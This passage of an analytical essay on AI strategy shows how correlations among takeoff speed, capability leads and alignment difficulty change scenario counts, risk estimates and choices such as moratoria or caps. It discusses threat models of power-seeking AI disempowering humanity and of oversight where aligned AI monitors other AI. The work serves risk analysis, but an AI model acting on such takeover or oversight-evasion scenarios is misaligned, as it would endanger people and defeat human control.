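None of the four has a slow takeoff with one dominant project, as Kokotajlo describes, or a fast takeoff with several winners, as in Critch's story. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, and received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 of impact ratings. The experts therefore hadn't judged the missing combinations to be impossible. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' ratings. For example, human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the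 pair scored 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening couldn't be higher than 0.51, and would be only 0.28 if the two were independent.

Kilian and colleagues removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, leaving 1,120. Each pair covers only two of the 14 conditions in a full scenario, so this doesn't mean that 15 million scenarios shrank to 1,120. A computer program then grouped pairs with similar scores into clusters. The user of this technique chooses the number of clusters, so having four futures is not evidence of how many combinations are plausible.

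Kilian and colleagues looked for conditions whose ratings were correlated and found two large groups. One leaned towards slow takeoff and distributed AI, and the other towards fast takeoff and centralised AI. But this could be only a correlation across people, because nobody rated how likely centralised AI would be if takeoff were fast.

Overlapping definitions can also make the reduction look larger than it is. *Definitions for Conditions*, a list whose categories closely match the study's, defines the highest capability level as human-level AI that can improve itself until it is superintelligent, and describes this as the standard hard takeoff, so high capability and fast takeoff go together by definition. A planner who lists them as separate variables and then deletes the mismatched combinations removes only scenarios that the double counting created.

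### Measuring the reduction

Counting the scenarios that survive is a crude measure, because a scenario with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 50% chance. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, takes the probabilities into account. For each scenario, multiply its probability p by log₂(1/p), then add up the results:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The entropy, H, is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The effective number of scenarios is 2^H, the number of equally likely scenarios that would leave someone just as uncertain. For example, eight scenarios with a probability of 1/8 each have an entropy of 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits, so the effective number of scenarios is 2³ = 8.

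Now suppose that fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and that lead size and alignment difficulty each "match" takeoff speed with a probability of 0.8. A large lead and hard alignment match a fast takeoff, while a small lead and easy alignment match a slow one. Suppose also that takeoff speed is the only link between the other two. The chance of a fast takeoff with a large lead and hard alignment is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other scenarios work the same way:

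| Type of scenario | How many | Probability of each | Entropy from each | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match takeoff speed | 2 | 0.32 | 0.526 | 1.052 |
| Only one matches | 4 | 0.08 | 0.292 | 1.166 |
| Neither matches | 2 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.226 |

The total is 2.444 bits, which is equivalent to about 5.4 equally likely scenarios (2^2.444). The two scenarios in which all three factors match have a combined probability of 64%, but the other six still matter because they account for the remaining 36%.

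The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths. The correlation is between takeoff speed and each of the other variables.

| Chance of a match | Correlation | Probability of the two main scenarios | Effective number of scenarios | Scenarios needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 49% | 6.8 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% | 5.4 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 81% | 3.8 | 4 |
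| 95% | 0.9 | 90% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

Strong correlations reduce the number of scenarios much more than weak ones. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.4 removes only 1.2 effective scenarios, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 removes 3. If hard alignment prevented half of all fast takeoffs, the correlation between speed and difficulty would be −0.26, and the effective number of combinations of the two would fall only from 3.9 to 3.7.

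Correlations remove a larger share of scenarios when there are more variables. If nine binary variables each match a tenth variable 80% of the time and are otherwise independent, the effective number of scenarios falls from 1,024 to about 181. That is an 82% reduction, compared with 32% for three variables. This helps explain how morphological analysis can remove 90% or more of a large set of scenarios. A planner with three variables shouldn't expect a similar reduction.

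A planner can't use a correlation to rule out scenarios without knowing its sign. Suppose lead size still matches takeoff speed 80% of the time, but the planner thinks fast takeoff is equally likely to go with hard alignment or with easy alignment. The two possibilities cancel out, so alignment is hard in half of the fast takeoffs and half of the slow ones. The effective number of scenarios rises from 5.4 to 6.6. Someone who gives equal weight to the arguments about jumps and about shared returns to research is roughly in this position.

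The same measure shows how much Martin, Bullock and Katzke's map leaves out. If takeoff speed has two equally likely values and matches the timeline 80% of the time, knowing the timeline reduces the uncertainty about takeoff speed from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Each cell of the map therefore still contains 1.65 effective takeoff speeds, compared with 2 if the two variables were independent.

When two variables are correlated, learning the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other on average, but some values increase it. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, learning that a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027 raises the chance of a very strong feedback loop from 17% to 35%. The effective number of possibilities (out of two, very strong or not) then rises from about 1.6 to 1.9.

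Averaging people's opinions can also leave the number of scenarios almost unchanged. In the 2020 survey, safety and governance researchers estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible if AI caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave 16% to a superintelligent AI taking over, 18% and 16% to the two parts of "What failure looks like", 26% to war or misuse, and 25% to anything else. The effective number of scenarios is 4.9 out of a possible 5. Individual researchers may have been much more confident, but a planner who trusted them all equally would have to prepare for all five.

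### Correlations have to be consistent with each other

Planners can't choose the three correlations freely, because two strong ones limit the third. If takeoff speed has a correlation of 0.8 with both lead size and alignment difficulty, the correlation between those two must be at least 0.28.

To see why, rescale each variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider the quantity

lead size + alignment difficulty − 1.6 × takeoff speed.

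The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, and for rescaled variables the covariance is the correlation. The separate variances here are 1, 1 and 1.6² = 2.56. Lead size and alignment difficulty contribute 2r. Each of them also contributes −2 × 1.6 × 0.8 = −2.56 through its correlation with takeoff speed. The total is

1 + 1 + 2.56 + 2r − 2.56 − 2.56 = 2r − 0.56.

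A variance can't be negative, so r must be at least 0.28. (The 1.6 is the multiplier that gives the strictest limit.)

This limit applies to variables of any kind, but a stricter one applies when each variable has two equally likely values, as in the eight-scenario example. If lead size and alignment difficulty each have a correlation of 0.8 with takeoff speed, each fails to match it 10% of the time. Lead size and alignment difficulty disagree only when exactly one of them fails to match takeoff speed, which happens at most 20% of the time. They therefore agree at least 80% of the time, so their correlation is at least 0.6.

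A planner could easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose they are convinced that fast takeoff both widens capability leads and makes alignment harder, and they set both correlations at 0.8. They might also think that hard alignment uses up leads, and so set the correlation between alignment difficulty and lead size at −0.3. Each judgement sounds reasonable, but no set of probabilities fits all three. If both 0.8 correlations hold, hard alignment can still use up part of the leader's lead, but not enough to outweigh the link through takeoff speed.

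Weaker correlations with takeoff speed put less constraint on the correlation between lead size and alignment difficulty. If both correlations with takeoff speed are 0.6, the general limit only requires the third to be at least −0.28, so it could be negative or positive. If the two are equal, the general limit forces the third to be positive only when both are above about 0.71.

Deleting pairs can produce the same contradiction. If the planner who made four deletions and kept only two scenarios also rules out a large lead with hard alignment, the only scenario with a fast takeoff disappears. The model now implies that takeoff must be slow, although the planner never chose to rule out a fast one. Checking each pair again wouldn't reveal the problem, because fast takeoff is still allowed with a large lead and with hard alignment, and the mistake shows up only when all three are combined.

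Ritchey warns about a related mistake, treating an indirect link as a direct one. If takeoff speed is a common cause of lead size and alignment difficulty, and has a correlation of 0.8 with each, the two will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even without a direct link. A planner who adds a direct link to explain this correlation counts the same evidence twice, and may delete scenarios that should have been kept. Ritchey advises checking whether each pair of variables is directly connected.

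### What a planner can safely delete

Scenarios that contradict themselves are safe to delete, such as one where takeoff takes both six months and five years. But most of the combinations that people want to remove from AI scenarios are only unlikely, and Ritchey uses a separate mark for pairs that are far-fetched but possible. If a planner in the 80% example deleted every scenario with a probability below 10%, six of the eight would go, and there would be a 36% chance that one of those six was the real future.

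An unlikely scenario can also be one of the most dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% in a scenario with probability 0.32 and 80% in one with probability 0.08. Each adds 0.064 to the total risk. The second might be a fast takeoff with a small lead and hard alignment, where the leader lacks the time to solve alignment and can't slow down much. In the study by Kilian and colleagues, "Emergence" was the least likely of the four futures and had the greatest consequences.

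Getting the sign of a correlation wrong is worse than ignoring the correlation. Suppose a planner expects fast takeoff to go with hard alignment 80% of the time and prepares only for the two main scenarios, which they think cover 64% of the probability. If fast takeoff actually goes with easy alignment 80% of the time, those two scenarios cover only 16%. Two scenarios picked at random from the eight would cover 25% on average.

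The link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is most exposed to this error, because there are serious arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation. The link between takeoff speed and capability leads is safer to use, but it depends on how soon followers benefit from the leader's progress. Ritchey recommends writing down the reason for each deletion as soon as the group makes it. A planner who rules out small leads in a fast takeoff "because followers can't use the leader's AI" will then know to restore those scenarios if the leader starts selling access to it.

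## How does assuming independence distort strategy advice?

Assuming independence can make a strategy look better or worse than it is, depending on the sign of the ignored correlation. The error is largest for plans that need several things to all go right. It disappears when each variable's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the others, and it may not change the decision when one outcome is far worse than the rest.

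### An estimate that left the correlation out

In the 2025 discussion under Raemon's *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt considered whether AI could keep its successors aligned during a takeoff. He assumed that a company already has AI it can trust with all its safety research and spends 5% of its resources on safety and the rest on making AI more capable. He guessed that the safety research would succeed if more than 100,000 AI agents could each do 20 years of work before AI became far more capable.

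Agents thinking 40 times as fast as people would need six months to do 20 years of research. Greenblatt gave a 65% chance that AI would become far more capable in less time than that, which would leave a 35% chance of success. But the agents would also speed up as they improved, first to about 3 and then about 10 times their original pace. He calculated that the same research might then fit into 0.05 years, or less than three weeks, and put the chance of success at roughly 80%. He called the model heavily oversimplified.

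In this estimate, takeoff speed is uncertain but the amount of research needed is fixed. Lifland's point about shared returns to research implies that the two are correlated, with fast takeoffs needing less alignment work. He said that including the correlation should push the chance of success further from 50%. Greenblatt didn't see why it would.

### Why the odds become more extreme

Suppose AI will do either 10 or 1,000 units of alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and alignment needs either 5 or 500 units, with each value equally likely. If the two amounts are independent, the research falls short only when AI does 10 units and alignment needs 500, so the chance of success is 75%. If alignment needs 500 units only when AI does 1,000, the chance rises to 100%. If it needs 500 only when AI does 10, the chance falls to 50%.

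Now suppose alignment needs either 20 or 2,000 units of research. The chance of success is 25% if the research needed and the research available are independent. It falls to zero if they rise together, because 10 units are available when 20 are needed, and 1,000 when 2,000 are needed. It rises to 50% if they move in opposite directions. A positive correlation therefore helps a planner who expects to have enough research and hurts one who expects to have too little.

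The same is true when both quantities can take any value. Suppose the logarithms of the research available and the research required follow normal distributions (bell curves), and that they are jointly normal, so that their difference does too. The chance of success is then

P = Φ(d / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂))

Here d is the average log of the research available minus the average log of the research required. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how uncertain the planner is about the research available and the research required, and ρ is the correlation between the two logs. Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below z.

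Research succeeds when the difference between the two logs is above zero. The average difference is d, and the square root is its standard deviation. A positive correlation shrinks that standard deviation because the two quantities tend to rise and fall together, so the outcome depends less on luck and more on whether d is positive or negative.

With logs to base 10, a standard deviation of 1 is a factor of ten, and d = 0.5 means that the typical amount of research available is about three times the typical amount required. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, the chances of success are:

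| | ρ = −0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 79% |
| d = −0.5 | 40% | 36% | 21% |

A slow takeoff gives AI more time to do alignment research, so ρ is positive under Lifland's argument. If fast takeoffs usually come from a jump that breaks old alignment methods, ρ is negative and the odds move towards 50%.

These differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose d = 0.5 and a government is choosing between going ahead with AI and slowing it down by treaty, which it thinks has a 70% chance of success. Under independence, going ahead has a 64% chance of success, so the treaty looks better. With a correlation of 0.8, that chance rises to 79%, and going ahead looks better.

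A second problem with Greenblatt's 80% is that he treated the research requirement as known. If the requirement were instead as uncertain as the amount of research available, and independent of it, his figure would fall to 72%. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two, it would be 76%, with 0.5 it would be 80% again, and with 0.8 it would be 91%. Leaving out both the uncertainty and the correlation therefore produces two errors that partly cancel. If returns to the two kinds of research are only modestly correlated, 80% is slightly too high on his other assumptions, although Lifland's objection on its own suggests that it is too low.

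### What news about takeoff speed should change

A planner who assumes independence will also react wrongly to news. Suppose d = 0.5 and the planner learns that takeoff is so fast that AI will do only a tenth of the alignment research they expected. Under independence, their estimate of the research required stays the same, and the chance of success falls by half. With a correlation of 0.8, they should also expect alignment to need only about a sixth as much research (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3), and with a correlation of −0.8, about six times as much.

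| Correlation | Before any news | A tenth of the expected research | Ten times the expected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 60% | 2% | Over 99% |
| 0 | 64% | 31% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 69% | 88% |

If lead size and alignment difficulty have a strong negative correlation, takeoff speed almost determines whether alignment will succeed. A planner who believes this should put a good deal of effort into keeping options open until the speed is clear, for example by preparing a treaty in advance. Waiting to learn the speed is much less valuable if the correlation is strongly positive, because the chance of success is then fairly good at either speed.

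The three planners start with similar chances of success, between 60% and 79%, but after the same report of a fast takeoff, those chances range from 2% to 69%. People who seem to agree on a strategy today could therefore disagree sharply once takeoff begins, even if none of them has changed their mind about how the variables are related.

### Plans that need two things at once

Suppose a plan works only if the leader has a large lead and takeoff is slow. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the plan works 25% of the time. Now suppose leads are large in 80% of fast takeoffs and 20% of slow ones. Large leads still have a 50% chance overall, but the plan's chance of working falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. A second plan that works 20% of the time, regardless of takeoff speed or lead size, is then twice as likely to succeed as the first, but a strategist who assumed independence would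 choose the first.

Cooperative Development comes close to a plan of this kind. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes its aim as maximising the time between responsible developers getting dangerous capabilities and irresponsible ones getting them. The strategy also works best in a slow takeoff, although it can succeed in a faster one.

The 10% figure assumes that slow takeoffs make large leads rare, but Cooperative Development needs a lead measured in time. That assumption is more plausible for capability leads than for clock-time leads, which may last longer when takeoff is slow. If long clock-time leads occur in 80% of slow takeoffs and 20% of fast ones, a plan that needs a long lead and a slow takeoff works 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. Using the wrong kind of lead could therefore throw the planner's estimate off by a factor of four.

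Adding conditions makes the problem worse. If the first plan also needs easy alignment, its chance under independence is 12.5%. If large leads occur in only 20% of slow takeoffs, and lead size and alignment difficulty are linked only through takeoff speed, the plan's chance is 8% when alignment is easy in 80% of slow takeoffs and 2% when it is easy in 20% of them.

### Arguments that multiply premises

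Arguments about AI risk tend to have many premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, found a median of five premises per argument and a maximum of 15. Someone who gives each of five premises a 50% chance and multiplies the probabilities will put the conclusion at about 3%, which is right only if the premises are independent.

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk by 2070:

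| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
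| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the calculation doesn't assume independence. But Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate how correlated the premises are. He also tried drawing each probability from a range, and noted that this misses some correlations too.

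Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* made this a central criticism. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will give each about 50%, which multiplies to about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the argument is about. Soares thought that if the first few steps are true, some underlying force is probably driving them all, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%. His own off-the-cuff numbers gave 69% for the six-step version and 77% for a three-step version.

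An underlying force that affects several premises can greatly change the chance that all of them are true. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, and each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true in the first kind and a 20% chance in the second. Each premise alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all six are true is 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%, about eight times the 1.6% expected under independence. A forecaster can get the same answer by multiplying six probabilities, but each must assume that the earlier premises are true, so they rise from 50% for the first premise to 68% for the second and about 80% by the fifth.

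Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. If an underlying force connects the premises, he would make that force a premise. One of his candidates was a fast takeoff with AI concentrated in few hands, which combines takeoff speed and lead size. He also told Soares that he was considering raising the fifth probability, because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage.

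Carlsmith saw little connection between how easy alignment really is and either how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. He thought any correlation would come mainly from learning whose judgement to trust. For example, if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one of these questions, that would be a reason to trust him on the others. A planner should still include this kind of correlation.

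### Mixing different people's answers

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tried to improve on Carlsmith's estimate by asking many people for their probabilities. He then made synthetic estimates by multiplying together answers to the six premises, each taken from a randomly chosen person. These estimates had a geometric mean of 1.6% and an ordinary mean of 9.6%. When he instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the geometric mean rose to about 2.3% and the ordinary mean to about 17.3%. Missing answers explain some of the difference, but Bates accepted that ignoring correlations might have roughly halved his result.

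Mixing different people's answers lowers the average estimate because it separates high answers that came from the same person. Suppose one person gives all six premises 90% and another gives them all 10%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.0001%, which average about 27%. If each premise's answer instead comes from either person at random, the average is 1.6%.

Which average is better depends on why people's answers are correlated. A pessimist may have noticed something real that makes all six premises more likely, in which case mixing the answers loses that insight. If the person is simply gloomy about everything, the correlation has nothing to do with AI, and mixing could remove a bias. Bates's survey can't show which explanation is right.

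### Safety measures that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities can also make people too optimistic about their protection against AI disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive very powerful AI. Technical barriers could prevent anyone from building it, people could ban it, it could turn out to be aligned, or human oversight could catch and disable dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

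Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that some oversight relies on aligned AI to watch other AI, so it can't work if alignment has failed. If half of the ways oversight could succeed rely on aligned AI, its chance of success falls from 50% to 25% if alignment fails, and the risk of disaster rises to 9.4%. If a third rely on aligned AI, a third on a ban and a third on neither, the risk is 10.4%.

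This correction is justified only for someone who chose 50% because they had no better number. Cappelen and colleagues define the chance that oversight works as the chance given that alignment has already failed, so anyone who thought carefully about that number has already allowed for the connection between the two failures. Grossi also acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about is controversial.

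### Why people overlook correlations

Experiments suggest that people often ignore correlations even when they know exactly what causes them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2017) paid participants to estimate a number from computer-generated clues. One group saw four independent clues. The other saw the first clue, followed by its average with each of the other three.

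In one round the true number was 10, and the independent clues were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, from which they could recover the original clues with simple arithmetic and reach the same 7.75. Averaging the messages directly gave 9.88, because the 12 counted several times. The mistake happened to give an estimate closer to the true number in this round, but across many rounds it pulls estimates too far towards the repeated clue.

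Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means fully accounting for the correlation and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 for the group with correlated messages, and higher pay only reduced it to 0.65. Most people either handled the correlation properly or ignored it almost completely. With only two messages to combine, the median fell to 0. When the experimenters added messages without making the arithmetic harder, the median rose to 0.25.

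When the same participants saw both the correlated and the independent clues, which drew their attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly. People could therefore do the calculation but often didn't notice that they needed to.

The experiments concern counting the same evidence twice, a narrower error than leaving a correlation out of a forecast. Planners make both errors. Gould and Bostock's estimates of what Anthropic's 14-day wait would achieve come from a model built by Lifland's group, so reading them alongside Lifland's own estimates provides much less than two independent opinions. Planners also face a more complex task than the one in the laboratory, with three uncertain variables and a dozen reports. A simple remedy is to copy the design that worked and write the probabilities under independence next to those that follow from one's own conditional judgements.

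### When correlation doesn't matter

Correlation does not affect a plan's average payoff if each variable adds to the payoff separately. Suppose a large lead is worth 10 points and a slow takeoff is worth 6, each with a 50% chance. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 points, however the two are correlated. Correlation does change the risk of getting neither, which is 25% if the two are independent but 10% if leads are large in 80% of fast takeoffs and 20% of slow ones.

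Now suppose that having both a large lead and a slow takeoff adds an extra 20 points, perhaps because the leader can then take a long pause. This bonus contributes 0.25 × 20 = 5 points under independence and 0.1 × 20 = 2 points with the correlation. The correlation changes only the bonus's contribution, so a planner can judge how much a correlation matters by estimating how much better or worse the combined effect of two conditions is than the sum of their separate effects.

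*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) calculates how large the error from assuming independence can get when a planner knows the chance of each event but not how the events are correlated. It defines the "correlation gap" as the ratio of a decision's expected cost under the worst possible correlation to its expected cost under independence.

In one example, a supplier has ten customers, each with a 50% chance of placing an order. Capacity for nine orders costs 9 if the supplier buys it early, and capacity for ten costs 12. Any unit bought late costs 1,024. If the orders are independent, all ten customers order only once in 1,024 times, so buying capacity for nine has an expected cost of 9 + 1 = 10 and looks like the better choice. If the customers either all order or all stay away, its expected cost is 9 + 512 = 521, while capacity for ten still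 costs 12.

The gap can be this large when each extra problem costs more than the one before. When each extra problem costs less, as when one emergency team can deal with all of them, Agrawal and colleagues proved that the expected cost under the worst correlation is at most 1.58 times the expected cost under independence. A fast takeoff, a small lead and hard alignment together look more like the supplier's problem, because each makes the others more dangerous.

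Correlation also doesn't affect the choice if the same strategy is best in every scenario. Protecting model weights from theft may be close to such a strategy, at least for a developer worried about China, because a theft would hurt at any takeoff speed.

### When the stakes matter more

One reader of Martin, Bullock and Katzke's strategy map objected that it recommends Cooperative Development too readily when alignment looks easy. The reader argued that even a modest chance of alignment being hard favours a moratorium, because a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be so much worse than an unnecessary moratorium. The reader made an exception for a moratorium likely to prevent people from ever building safe AI.

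Suppose that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, that going ahead causes one whenever alignment is hard, and that a moratorium prevents it but loses 5 points by delaying benefits. The moratorium is then better if the chance of hard alignment is above 5%. A planner who sees a fast takeoff might put that chance at 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the correlation they assume. All three are above 5%, so the correlation doesn't affect the choice. If the moratorium lost 30 points, a planner at 20% would go ahead, while one at 50% or 80% would still choose the moratorium.

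In reply, the map's makers said that it shows the best strategy for someone who is certain of the timeline and the difficulty of alignment. They agreed that including uncertainty would favour a moratorium more. But they thought a moratorium is the hardest of the three strategies to get governments to adopt. They also thought a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because the countries that stopped would lose the chance to develop defences before someone else built dangerous AI.

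Their reply makes correlation matter to the decision again. If a moratorium has only a 10% chance of working and leaves the risk unchanged if it fails, it is worth the 5-point downside only when the chance of hard alignment is above 5 / (100 × 0.1) = 50%. The planners at 20% and 80% therefore disagree again. A failed attempt might also raise the risk. Grossi describes a case where people cut research funding after a warning, someone builds powerful AI anyway, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date.

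### Choosing when the sign is unknown

A planner who can't tell whether fast takeoff goes with hard or easy alignment can compare strategies under several joint distributions. Suppose a planner has three options:

- Go ahead, and use AI to do alignment research during takeoff.
- Cap AI development by treaty now.
- Go ahead, but prepare a cap that would take effect if AI capability suddenly jumped.

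The next table gives invented chances of success for each. Preparing the cap lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points in most scenarios, but it sometimes prevents failure when takeoff is fast and alignment is hard.

| Strategy | Fast, hard | Fast, easy | Slow, hard | Slow, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Cap now | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Go ahead with a cap ready | 20% | 85% | 55% | 85% |

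If fast takeoff and hard alignment each have a 50% chance, the overall chances of success are as follows:

| Strategy | Alignment is hard in 20% of fast takeoffs | 50% (independent) | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 69% | 60% | 51% |
| Cap now | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Go ahead with a cap ready | 66.5% | 61.25% | 56% |

Each strategy comes first in one column. Going ahead with a cap ready is never more than 2.5 points behind the best option, while going ahead without one can be 7 points behind and capping now 11. A planner who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake would therefore prepare the cap. One who wants the best result under the worst correlation, as in Agrawal and colleagues' approach, would cap AI now. That rule is very cautious because it gives full weight to a correlation the planner may consider unlikely.

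If the planner thinks the 20% and 80% columns are equally likely, each strategy's average success rate equals its rate under independence, so assuming independence is a reasonable way to make a single choice between these three options. But it hides the value of learning which column is right. A planner who knew would go ahead in the 20% case and cap AI in the 80% case, and would succeed 63.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.25% for the best choice made without knowing. Research that settled the sign of the correlation could therefore raise the chance of success by up to 2.25 percentage points.

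The planner also doesn't need to know the correlation precisely. With these numbers, going ahead is best if alignment is hard in less than 40% of fast takeoffs, and capping AI now is best if it is hard in more than about 69% of them. Preparing the cap is best in between, so two advisers who put the figure at 45% and 65% should give the same advice.
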